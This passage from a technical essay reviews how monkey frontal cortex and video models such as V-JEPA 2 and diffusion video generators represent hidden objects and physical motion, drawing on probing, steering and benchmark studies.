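| The ball's true hidden position and velocity | 61% |

The two best vision networks therefore predicted the neurons' activity almost as well as the ball's true position did, even though they weren't trained on the game. The ball's hidden position was also easier to decode from networks that predicted the neurons better, with a correlation of about 0.70 across all the networks.

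The version without the module is a weak baseline, because its output stays the same throughout the hidden period while the neurons' activity changes. Adding a signal that only tracks elapsed time might improve its score. But changing over time was clearly not enough to produce a good match. A third vision network, which had the same design as one of the best two and was trained on videos from the same collection, scored at most 18%. Networks trained to predict every pixel didn't match well either, and one of them predicted that the Pong ball would stand still.

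### An answer before the ball disappears

The recordings also show what looks like the shortcut. Rajalingham and colleagues could decode the ball's end point from the monkeys' neurons about a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, long before it went behind the occluder. None of the networks trained on the game showed this early signal. When the end point decoded from the early signal was off, the monkey tended to misplace the paddle in the same direction.

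The monkeys may have made a quick guess and then refined it by tracking the ball. But the early signal may also be a by-product of the ball's position and velocity, which together determine the end point. The researchers predicted the end point nearly as well from decoded position and velocity as by decoding it directly. They say they can't tell whether the monkeys used the early signal, citing "the inherent limitations of decoding analyses without causal manipulations".

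The same limitation applies to the tracking signal. A monkey could aim the paddle using an early guess while its neural activity tracked the ball for another purpose, such as checking that guess.

### Disturbing the neurons

The simplest intervention to test whether the monkey relies on the tracked position would be to silence DMFC only while the ball is hidden. If the monkey then missed the ball, DMFC would be necessary for the task, but perhaps only for moving the paddle. As a control, experimenters could silence DMFC for the same length of time while the ball is visible.

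No one appears to have silenced or stimulated DMFC while a monkey intercepted a hidden ball, but some experiments have done so during other tasks. Sommer and Tehovnik (1999), in *Reversible inactivation of macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, silenced it with a local anaesthetic while monkeys made single eye movements or held their gaze still, and found only mild, infrequent problems. So if silencing DMFC impaired interception, a general loss of eye control would probably not be the reason. *Preselection of potential target spaces based on partial information* (2024) reports that electrical stimulation of the supplementary eye field biased which part of space monkeys preselected. Activity there can therefore affect where a monkey expects to act, but the task had no hidden moving object.

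Stimulation could provide a more specific test if experimenters could shift the decoded position by a known amount. Suppose they push it up by 3 degrees while the ball is hidden. A monkey that relies on a running estimate should put the paddle 3 degrees too high. If the ball is about to bounce off the top wall, the same push should put the paddle 3 degrees too low, because the bounce reverses the error:

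$$2H - (u+3) = (2H-u) - 3.$$

A push that merely nudged the hand upward would move the paddle up in both cases. A monkey that had fixed its aim before the ball disappeared shouldn't react to the shift.

Even a clear result would leave open whether a higher level sends the ball's position to a lower one, because the networks trained on the game have no separate higher level and the recordings come only from DMFC. Bosco and colleagues describe neurons in the parietal cortex that stay active while a moving object is hidden, as if they represented its motion. Silencing DMFC while recording from those neurons would show whether their signal depends on DMFC. The influence could also run the other way, since Rajalingham and colleagues suggest that parietal or other frontal areas may supply the information DMFC needs to start tracking.

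## Where video models encode motion, and what their output leaves out

The networks that played Pong were tiny, whereas the large video models of 2025 and 2026 have up to billions of weights and learn from footage without labels for object positions. These models are transformers without a top-down path like the one in BRIMs, so we can't ask whether their lower layers rely on their higher ones, only which layers contain a latent state, such as an object's direction of motion, and whether later layers or the model's output use it.

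These models process a whole clip at once, and each frame can attend to both earlier and later frames. If a ball is hidden in frame 8 and back in view in frame 14, the part of the network that handles frame 8 can receive the ball's position from frame 14. A probe could then read the hidden position even though the model never tracked it. To prevent this, the clip has to end before the ball comes back.

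### A jump a third of the way up

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2 layer by layer. An encoder turns a video into an internal description. The probes had to classify clips from IntPhys, a set of matched computer-generated videos, as possible or impossible. In the impossible clips, an object may vanish, turn from a cube into a cone or suddenly reverse its path.

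In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) in the early layers, then jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way up. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions didn't reliably.

To find out what becomes readable at that depth, the researchers made 392 short clips of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but could read the direction reliably only from about a third of the way up. Probes on single patches help explain the difference. In the early layers, information about direction was scattered over many patches and tied to particular places. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, it became readable from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked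 on the other half. So direction becomes readable at least partly because the network reformats information it already has, making it available across the whole picture.

The ball's direction is a latent state in the sense that no single frame shows it, but the ball itself is never hidden in these clips, so the result doesn't show whether the network tracks hidden objects. IntPhys includes hidden objects, but its probes evaluate whole clips. An encoder could detect that an object has vanished by comparing the frames before and after it was hidden, without representing its position in between.

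Joseph and colleagues also asked whether the network uses direction to judge plausibility. At layer 8, the direction probes together read 136 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions. Those dimensions contained 12.9% of what the plausibility probes read, close to the 13.3% expected from a random set of 136. They conclude that the model doesn't reuse direction for the plausibility task. I think this goes too far, because the network could compute plausibility from direction and store the result in other dimensions. A better test would reverse the encoded direction halfway through a clip and check whether the plausibility probe's answer changes.

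### Suppressing attention to nearby patches

The model divides each clip into 8 time steps, each with a grid of 14 by 14 patches. In the layers where the jump occurs, some attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) attend mostly to patches nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues tested whether this local attention matters by setting the weights on nearby patches to zero and rescaling the rest.

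| Attention removed | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and up to 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

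Removing attention to either patches nearby in space or adjacent time steps hardly affects the direction score, but removing both almost destroys it. The network can evidently get the ball's direction in more than one way, and an experimenter who blocked only one would have thought that nearby attention was unimportant.

Removing attention up to three time steps away reduces plausibility judgements almost to guessing, but direction can still be read with an $R^2$ of 0.83. A readable direction is therefore not enough to judge plausibility, even if the same attention heads contribute to both.

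Image classification accuracy barely changes in most of these tests, so the damage isn't a general breakdown. Accuracy drops under heavier suppression, to 11.2% in the most extreme combined condition. The reported conditions don't include a control that removes the same amount of attention in other layers.

This intervention shows that the network needs nearby attention to build a readable representation of direction. But the direction and plausibility scores come from probes, so the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses that representation to predict anything.

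### Steering the direction of motion

The steering experiment seems to address use more directly. Joseph and colleagues trained a series of linear probes for direction, deleting what each one read before training the next, as in amnesic probing. The probes' weights together define a subspace, a set of dimensions within the layer's activations. If the columns of $V$ span that subspace, the edit is

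$$x^* = V c^* + x_\perp,$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of the activations outside the subspace and $c^*$ is a set of values chosen so that all the probes give the target direction.

The researchers tried to steer balls rolling in eight evenly spaced directions towards one of those directions, which requires an average turn of 90 degrees. When they moved the activations using a single probe, the decoded direction was still more than 80 degrees from the target on average, so the edit did almost nothing. When they used all the probes, the error was below 0.5 degrees.

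Both errors are measured with probes. The edit chooses $c^*$ to make the steering probes agree on the target, so the error is bound to be tiny if the same probes measure it. A stricter test in the appendix used a separate probe trained on other videos. Steering with 20 probes reduced that probe's error from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees, so the edit affects more than the probes used to make it.

But the separate probe reads the same layer that the researchers edited, and they didn't check whether V-JEPA 2's own prediction changed. The experiment therefore shows that direction is spread over dozens of dimensions and that an edit has to change many of them together, but not that anything later in the model depends on them. To test that, researchers could make the full edit at layer 8, run the remaining layers and the predictor, and check whether the predicted description matches that of a ball rolling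 the new way.

Another experiment in the paper tests something closer to prediction. Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the output of each encoder layer and measured how well its errors distinguished impossible events from possible ones. The middle layers gave the best results. However, a new predictor can learn to use whatever layer it receives, much like a very large probe. Even the earliest layer gave surprisingly good results, which the researchers attribute to the predictor's own learning. V-JEPA 2's original predictor works from the encoder's final output, where plausibility was harder to read out than in the middle layers.

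Alam also steered a video encoder, VideoMAE, by adding the plausibility probe's direction to its activations. A strong enough edit made the probe classify every test video as impossible or every one as possible, depending on the edit's sign. Edits at layers 0 to 5 worked, but edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect. Alam takes this as evidence that the relevant representation is at layer 5 or below. But Alam scored every edit with a probe at layer 5, and later layers don't feed back into earlier ones, so edits at layers 6 to 11 couldn't have changed the probe's output whatever those layers represented.

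### Later peaks, early peaks and shortcuts

Other studies disagree about which layers physics is easiest to decode from. Punzo and colleagues probed each encoder at four depths, which is too few to locate a jump in probe performance but enough to check for a decline towards the output. They found no decline for V-JEPA 2 on their paired videos, where all three types of probe performed best at the final layer of the four tested.

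On the other benchmark, IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random guessing would get one scene in six right. A nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 16% a quarter of the way through the network, no better than chance, and 54% three quarters of the way through. The early layers again do worst, but the best layer depends on the videos and the probe.

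In Alam's VideoMAE, by contrast, the probe did almost as well on the first layer as on the best one (69.8% against 70.1%). The first layer has had only one round of attention, so it probably hasn't computed an object's path behind a screen. The probe may instead be using some simpler difference between possible and impossible clips, perhaps at the best layer too.

Punzo and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by shuffling the frames of each clip. On IntPhys2, shuffling left V-JEPA 2.1's score unchanged for two of the three probe types. Repeating a single frame lowered both scores sharply, so these probes needed several frames but apparently not their order. For example, a probe might detect that an object is missing from a frame in which nothing could be covering it. However, the test had only 51 scenes, and the probes may have got different scenes right after shuffling, even though the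 total was the same. Shuffling lowered the scores of most other models on IntPhys2 and of every model on the paired videos, where the drops ranged from 8 to 49 points.

The jump that Joseph and colleagues found may also have a more general explanation. It appeared when they trained probes to detect shuffled videos, but not when they trained them to classify images or count objects. Detecting a shuffled video requires information about the order of events, but not about whether objects persist. So the jump could mark the point where the network's representation of time becomes easy to read, which would make several things easier to detect, including physical plausibility.

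### What video generators compute

A video generator produces pictures, so an experimenter can check whether an edit changes what the model shows. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, working on a compressed version of the video. At each step, a transformer processes the whole noisy clip and estimates how to make it slightly cleaner. The result becomes the input to the next step, so the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer only as a partly cleaned video.

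To probe a generator on videos whose plausibility is known, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran the process backwards. They began with a real compressed video $Z_1$ and took small steps back towards the noise $Z_0$:

$$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - \Delta t_k\, v_\theta(Z_{t_{k+1}}, t_{k+1}).$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the change the model would normally make, and $\Delta t_k$ is the step size. At each step they recorded the transformer's activations and trained linear probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones. The probes averaged 81.27% accuracy on the generator WAN-1.3B, while probes on the compressed videos scored 50%, no better than guessing.

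Like the lower layer of BRIMs, the compressed videos must contain the information, because a decoder can reconstruct the pictures from them. The transformer puts it into a form that a linear probe can read. Probes again worked best on middle or later layers, such as block 22 of 30 in WAN.

Esmati and colleagues also report that WAN beat V-JEPA 2, whose probes averaged 71.36%. But this comparison averages accuracy over all layers, which lowers the score of a model whose early layers perform near chance. Punzo and colleagues compared the best layers and, with their most powerful probe, found that a different generator, LTX-Video, usually did worse than the encoders.

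Esmati and colleagues tested which layers matter for generation by adding noise to one block at a time while the model made a video. They then ran the finished video backwards and used their probes to score its plausibility. In WAN, noise had the largest effects in blocks 0 to 8, well before the block where plausibility was easiest to read. They suggest that the early blocks establish the physics and the middle ones make it readable. Noise in the early blocks may also simply damage the picture more, because it affects every later block.

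Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on generators in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They rendered 200 videos for each of three simulated scenes, with rolling, colliding or thrown balls, and probed three generators for exact physical quantities. They also trained the same probes on the models' input. The strength of gravity was a particularly good test because measuring a ball's acceleration takes several frames. Probes read gravity with an $R^2$ of only 0.07–0.12 from a single frame of the clean compressed video, but 0.41–0.81 from the transformer's activations for a single frame. The transformer must therefore have combined information from several frames. It stored the result mainly near the ball, where 1–2% of the patches gave better readings than an average over all patches.

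With the collision videos, information also moved from later frames to earlier ones. Probes could predict a ball's speed after a collision from activations for frames before it, scoring 51% to 80% as high as they did on the later frames. The speeds before and after the collision were almost unrelated, so a probe couldn't have inferred one from the other. A probe for a hidden ball therefore can't be trusted if the model also receives the frames in which the ball returns.

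Kneifl and colleagues then tried to change the direction in which a generated ball rolls. They chose random starting points from which the ball normally rolled left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's "right" direction during the early, noisy steps. This made the ball roll right in some of the videos from all three models, while pushing towards "left" never made it roll right. A text prompt asking for a ball that rolls right worked in 30% of cases for one model and 4% or less for the other two. Pushing the activations towards "right" worked more often than the prompt in every model.

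This is better evidence of use than either encoder experiment provides, because the effect appears in the model's own video. But the push used a different vector for each patch and time step, so it could have added a rough pattern of where a ball rolling right should appear, either instead of an abstract direction of motion or along with it. Adding one shared vector everywhere didn't work, and the researchers couldn't steer other quantities such as speed or gravity. Repeating the edit with the ball starting in a different part of the picture would help separate the two explanations.

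### Events out of view

Despite these findings, two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that a generator usually can't keep an event going while it is out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with prompts in which something happens while the camera turns away and comes back. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed, but it may still be on the floor, have vanished or have turned into two cats.

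Of the 9,600 videos, only 2,073 hid the target and brought it back clearly enough to judge. In many of the others, the camera never really turned away from the target. Another AI model scored the target's state by answering a set of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 0.64 is an average of that model's probabilities, not the share of videos that were right.

| Model | Videos with a judgeable return | State while visible | State on return |
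|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3 billion weights | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

A Wan model about ten times larger produced more returns that could be judged, but they scored slightly lower. Models also did worse when an object changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than when it moved. Gen3C scored 0.711 on return for objects that moved and 0.559 for objects that changed in place. It stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, which helps it put objects back where they were but doesn't show how they have changed since.

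Lu and colleagues conclude that models resume an event from where it was when the camera left, but the scores alone don't establish this. For several models, the state score is higher on return than while the target is visible, probably in part because the two averages come from different sets of videos. A fair test has to compare the same kind of event with and without the interruption.

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, made that comparison for two generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro. Their 225 tasks include pouring water, falling dominoes and a deflating air mattress. To hide an event, they prompted for something to cover the scene or for the lights to go out partway through. The event progressed in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view, but in only 17.4% when it was hidden. The 17.4% is supposed to be an average, but it equals Veo 3's score in the main results,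 where Sora 2 Pro scored 13.1%. The average should be nearer 15%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Models that let the user control the camera did even worse, with the event progressing in at most 3.4% of videos. When they kept an event going, they often ignored the instruction to turn the camera. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because much of the footage with elaborate camera movement shows scenes where nothing else moves.

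### Why both can be true

The probes and the benchmarks test different abilities. Esmati and colleagues, and Kneifl and colleagues, gave the generators videos of the complete event, so the activations could describe the motion because the frames, though noisy, already contained it. In the benchmarks, a generator has to infer the missing part of the event and then draw its result. A model may detect that a ball is accelerating without being able to infer the position of a hidden ball.

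The comparison by Ma and colleagues makes a general lack of physical knowledge unlikely, at least for the events they tested, because the same models usually continue an event that stays in view. While a mattress is visible, each frame shows how far it has deflated, and the next frame needs only a small change. During a blackout, the correct frames are all black, so the model has to relate the last visible frame directly to the first one after the lights return and allow for the time between them. Attention can connect those two frames, but a video in which the mattress has deflated no further also looks smooth and realistic.

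Diffusion may add to the difficulty because the transformer recomputes its activations at every denoising step and passes only the partly denoised video to the next. The black frames, like frames of a closed curtain, have no visible place to store an estimate of how far the mattress has deflated, so the model may have to recompute it at every step.

None of these studies probed a generator while it was failing to continue a hidden event. Suppose the model shows water pouring into a glass, covers the glass for two seconds, and then reveals it with the water level unchanged. An experimenter could train a probe for the water level on visible glasses and apply it to the covered frames, while preventing those frames from attending to later ones. If the decoded level rises, the model is tracking the water but not drawing the result. If it stays flat, the experimenter could push the activations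 towards a higher level and see whether the glass is fuller when it reappears.

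## What a video model's predictor keeps of a hidden object

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (October 2026), Xie and Alanwar ran a test much like this one on V-JEPA 2 instead of a video generator. They hid a ball from the model and compared its prediction for the hidden region to how it represented that region with and without the ball. By their main measure, the prediction lost a moving ball in about a quarter of a second.

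### An encoder and a predictor

V-JEPA 2 consists of two transformers, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained together on more than a million hours of video. The encoder divides a clip into tubelets, blocks two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. During training, most of the tubelets are missing from its input. The predictor receives the tokens of the visible tubelets, plus placeholders that mark where the missing ones belong, and predicts the tokens that the encoder would have produced there:

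$$\min_{E,P}\; \left\lVert P\big(E(x_{\text{visible}}),\, m\big) - \bar{E}(x)_m \right\rVert_1.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $m$ is the set of missing positions. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. Training doesn't adjust this copy directly. If it did, the networks could reach zero error by producing the same output for every video.

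V-JEPA 2 has no top-down path, so the experiment tests whether the predictor uses what the encoder's tokens contain.

V-JEPA 2 takes its method of hiding tubelets in training from the original V-JEPA. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) describes masks that cover large blocks at the same place in every frame, about 90% of the video in all. A block missing from only some frames would be too easy to fill in, because neighbouring frames are so alike. As a result, the predictor never trains on a place that was in view a moment earlier, such as the spot where a ball has just disappeared.

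### Two worlds that differ in one strip

Xie and Alanwar rendered simple videos in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving above it. Halfway through, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions are identical until then, and afterwards they differ only in the strip where the ball would travel.

The model receives about half a second of video with the ball in view, followed by the rest of the video without the strip. The missing input hides the ball, so no curtain appears in the picture. The predictor then fills in the strip's tokens. The encoder also processes both complete versions of the video, producing two reference representations, $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$. The scene counts as "present" if the prediction $\hat{z}$ is closer to $z_{\text{present}}$ than to $z_{\text{absent}}$ at the place where the ball should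 be by then.

They repeated this for 60 scenes with balls of four sizes. A score of 92% means the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 55 of the 60 scenes, not that the model gives the ball a 92% chance of being there.

The score doesn't show how close the calls were, so Xie and Alanwar also report a signed distance:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}.$$

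A perfect prediction of the ball gives $e = 1$, and a perfect prediction of the empty strip gives $e = -1$. If the two references are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 20.3 units from the empty one and 20 from the one with the ball, then $e$ is 0.03 and the scene only barely counts as "present". Values this small are normal here because the predictor also makes errors unrelated to the ball, which add to both distances.

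50% isn't the right baseline, because a prediction of plain background would be closer to the empty version whatever the model had retained. The main control uses scenes in which no ball ever appears. In another, the ball rolls out of the picture as the strip goes missing, so a ball has been in the scene but shouldn't be in the strip. Xie and Alanwar also scored a copy of the last view, using the encoder's tokens from the last visible frames as the prediction. A model that froze the picture would get this score.

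### Gone in a quarter of a second

These are the results for ViT-H, the middle one of three model sizes. Each time is the start of a two-frame tubelet.

| Scenes counted as "present", by seconds since the ball was visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Control: no ball drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
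| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Control: no ball drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

At time 0, 30% and 67% of scenes count as "present" even without a ball, so the high scores at that time are less impressive than they seem. From 0.53 seconds on, a stationary ball counts as present in 41% of scenes on average, well above the control but far below the copy.

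The drop from 92% to 0% can't be due to the predictor failing to work out the ball's path, because the ball moves only 6.4 pixels between one tubelet and the next, less than half the width of a patch, and the copy of the last view still scores 100% at that point. The ball's size doesn't explain the drop either, because from 0.53 seconds on, scores were no higher for the largest balls than for the smallest. The smallest and largest models had also dropped to 0% and 17% on the moving ball at 0.27 seconds.

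Xie and Alanwar added a third version, in which the ball stops where it was last seen. The prediction was usually still closest to the version with no ball, so the predictor had not just left the ball at its old position.

### The encoder's information and the predictor's output

A linear probe on the encoder's tokens detected the ball in every scene, even when its radius was only 4 pixels. The ball was in full view during this test, so the result rules out poor vision but does not test memory.

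In a better test, an opaque box closed over the ball and either stayed put or carried it along. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear probe on the box's tokens detected with 91–100% accuracy whether the ball was inside. The box never opened in these clips, so later frames couldn't reveal the answer. But the closed box's tokens can still contain information taken directly from earlier frames that show the ball. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that the model doesn't maintain this information as a state from one clip to the next.

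In matched videos, the box opens and the predictor has to predict what is inside. The researchers' comparison rule counted the ball as present in 5% of scenes after half a second in a moving box, and in none after two seconds. To check whether the rule caused this result, they trained a probe to tell the encoder's tokens with a ball from those without one, and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

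That probe may be too strict. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *The JEPA Predictor*, used V-JEPA 2's predictor and a related one to fill in the covered parts of photographs. V-JEPA 2's output seemed uninformative when measured by its distance from the encoder's tokens, but a classifier trained on pictures completed with that output recognised such pictures well. In pilot tests, a classifier trained on complete pictures did little better than guessing on the filled-in ones. The predictor may therefore represent a ball in a format that the encoder's probe doesn't detect. The mismatch can't be total in Xie and Alanwar's scenes, because in the first hidden tubelet the same probe found a moving ball in 68% of them and in none of the control scenes.

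A new probe trained on the predictor's output gave the opposite result. It distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from either control with 99–100% accuracy, however long the box had been closed. But these scenes also differ from the controls in what was visible beforehand, and a trained probe can use any trace of that difference. The result shows that information about the past reaches the predictor's output, but not whether the output represents a ball at that place. The conclusion therefore depends on the readout, as it did in the tests by Punzo and colleagues.

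### A trace of the ball

Xie and Alanwar's third measure ignores errors that are unrelated to the ball. It averages the tokens over the region and asks how far the prediction lies along the line from the empty version to the one with the ball:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}.$$

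The angle brackets denote the dot product. An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to the empty strip and 1 to the ball. Half a second after a moving ball disappears, $\alpha$ is 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there was never a ball and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. So the ball's past shifts the prediction by 0.29, about 40% of the shift in the copy. This shift measures reliance on the past because the visible surroundings are the same in both runs and only the past differs.

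The trace represents the ball's expected position and fades slowly, to 0.33 after 2.9 seconds. When the ball rolled out of the picture instead, $\alpha$ was only 0.15–0.19. In the closed box the trace is weaker, falling from 41% of the copy's trace after half a second to 14% after 2.9 seconds.

A value of 0.43 has no obvious translation into a probability that the ball is there. It would mean a 43% chance if it came from an ideal predictor trained on squared error, whose best guess is the average of the possible outcomes. But V-JEPA 2 is trained on absolute error, and Bardes and colleagues show, for a single number, that the best guess is then the median. With two possible outcomes, the median is the likelier one, so an ideal predictor would give the same output for a ball with a 45% chance of being there as for one with a 5% chance. An output that reads as "absent" could therefore come from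 a predictor that assigns the ball a fairly high probability.

Xie and Alanwar suggest calibrating all three measures on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known, but haven't done so. They lead with the "present" or "absent" verdict because it is what someone using the predictor's output would get. That makes sense for judging the model as a planning tool, but the trace is better evidence of whether any information about the ball survives.

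### When the surroundings disappear too

The main test leaves the rest of the picture visible, whereas V-JEPA 2 trained with about 90% of the video missing. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried two queries closer to its training. In the first, they hid a block of the picture ahead of the ball in every frame and let the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. In the second, they also hid a random 90% of everything outside the block and the ball's approach. The results for ViT-H follow.

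| Seconds since the ball entered the hidden region | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0% | 18% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Block hidden in every frame | 52% | 30% | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| Block hidden, plus 90% of the surroundings | 87% | 95% | 87% | 90% | 27% |

With most of the surroundings hidden, ViT-H keeps the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the matching control without a ball stays near 2% after the first tubelet. So the released model can carry a hidden ball forward, which the main test alone would not have shown. But hiding the surroundings did not help the other two model sizes.

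The predictor seems to fill in the block from whatever is visible around it at the same moment, and to use the past more when little is visible there. This resembles a Kalman filter, which relies more on its own estimate when observations are poor, except that a filter tracking the ball would give the same answer in the last two rows of the table. The ball is equally hidden in both, and the background beside the block contains no evidence about whether the ball is behind it. Compared with such a filter, the model uses the past too little when background is visible.

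Another test suggests that the predictor fills in from nearby input. Xie and Alanwar left the strip visible in the last four frames, so the predictor's input showed the ball both before and after the gap. An observer would infer that the ball had been there in between. The prediction changed only in the last hidden tubelet, from 0% to 15%.

Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that the training masks cause this deficit. When a block is missing from every frame but its neighbours are visible, the predictor can learn to construct it from those neighbours without using the past. But some of their own results count against this explanation. Predictors trained on rendered scenes with only this kind of mask retained a moving ball for 1.6 seconds. Continued training on natural video with the same masks also raised the smallest model's retention to between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds. These masks alone therefore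 don't produce the deficit, and the researchers don't know which other difference from the original training does.

The result with sparse surroundings also has a simpler explanation: ViT-H works better on input that resembles its training input. One could test between the two explanations by hiding only the tubelets next to the block in one run, and an equal number far from it in another. If the predictor uses earlier frames because it has nothing nearby to fill in from, hiding the neighbours should help much more than hiding the distant tubelets.

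### Teaching the predictor about boxes

Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball may enter a box that later opens. The predictor had to fill in the inside of the opened box. For balls hidden in a moving box for half a second, training raised the share of scenes in which the ball counted as present from 5% to 100%. The share stayed at 100% for hidden periods up to 2.9 seconds, and both controls stayed at 0%. Since the encoder hadn't changed, it must already have been supplying the information the predictor needed.

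The training scenes came from the same renderer as the test, so a perfect score on that test is not surprising. With natural video as the background, the trained predictor scored 85–97%.

The researchers describe the result as a prior, meaning an assumption that contrary evidence doesn't change. When the last frames showed an empty strip, this predictor still predicted that the moving ball was present in 65–100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds into the gap. This doesn't clearly show a fixed assumption, because a ball that is there at the start and gone at the end must have disappeared at some point. Nothing in the video shows when, so it is reasonable to expect the ball in the first half of the gap. A model they trained on videos of real hands gives clearer evidence, because it predicted that the ball was present in 80–100% of scenes throughout the gap.

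A third predictor came closer to meeting the definition of a belief. It trained on natural video with masks that hid a block only from some moment onwards, so it had to fill in places that had recently been visible. It kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but when the last frames showed no ball, its score at 0.8 seconds fell from 63% to 5%. It was still a poor tracker, because in 77% of scenes its prediction at 0.8 seconds was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last seen.

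Such training can also go wrong, as experiments with hands show. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to an open palm in real videos and let the hand close and reopen. Here the encoder itself lost most of the information about the coin, with a probe's accuracy falling from 75–89% on the open palm to 56–59% on the closed hand. When they trained only the predictor, it predicted that the coin would reappear in 75% of the cases where the coin was inside the hand. But it also predicted this in every case where the coin had been removed before the hand closed, because it had learned that a hand that once held a coin will show one again.

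After training that also updated the encoder and included examples with the coin removed, the model predicted the coin in all eight unseen videos where it should have, and in none of the controls. Only three of those eight videos had a version with the coin removed.

### IntPhys scores as evidence of permanence

The usual evidence that V-JEPA models understand object permanence is that their prediction error is higher for impossible events. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had the original V-JEPA predict the next frames' tokens and used the prediction error as a measure of surprise. On IntPhys, the impossible video in a pair produced the larger error 98% of the time, compared with close to 50% for untrained networks.

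A high score of this kind doesn't require a long memory. In the version that Xie and Alanwar used, the model receives two frames, predicts the next 14, less than two seconds of video, and then starts over. If the ball was already hidden in those two frames, the model has no information about it. Garrido and colleagues found that short contexts like this tended to work best. In an appendix, they suggest that a model may struggle with a ball that appears early and is then hidden, but leave the question to further experiments.

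A model that always expected an empty scene would not get such a score either. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) explain in *IntPhys 2* that the videos come in sets of four, so that the same ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after another. That model would be wrong when a ball should return and right when no ball had been there, so it would score 50%. Some of V-JEPA's success probably comes from impossible events in plain view, since Garrido and colleagues report lower accuracy when the event happens behind an occluder.

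Xie and Alanwar's trained predictors show how far the score and the belief can diverge. The table gives the IntPhys accuracy of ViT-H predictors after 3,000 training steps on different rendered scenes, under two scoring rules. The second rule takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Hidden moving ball present at 1.07 s |
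|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Balls in boxes, with the opened box to fill in | 93.3% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Similar scenes, without masks on the opened box | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

The predictor trained on opened boxes gained nine points under the first rule, but so did one that never learned to keep a ball in a box. The predictor trained on scenes without motion scored almost as well, although it quickly lost track of a moving ball. Even training on scenes in which no object stays in place raised the score, so part of the gain must come from adapting to rendered images. The model that had learned about coins in hands dropped to 27–31%, well below chance.

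The second column needs some caution because the researchers' version of that rule gives the released ViT-H only 70.0%, whereas published scores for V-JEPA models range from 87% to 98%. They use this version only to compare their own models. The comparison under the first rule is enough to show that a higher IntPhys score isn't by itself evidence of better memory for hidden objects.

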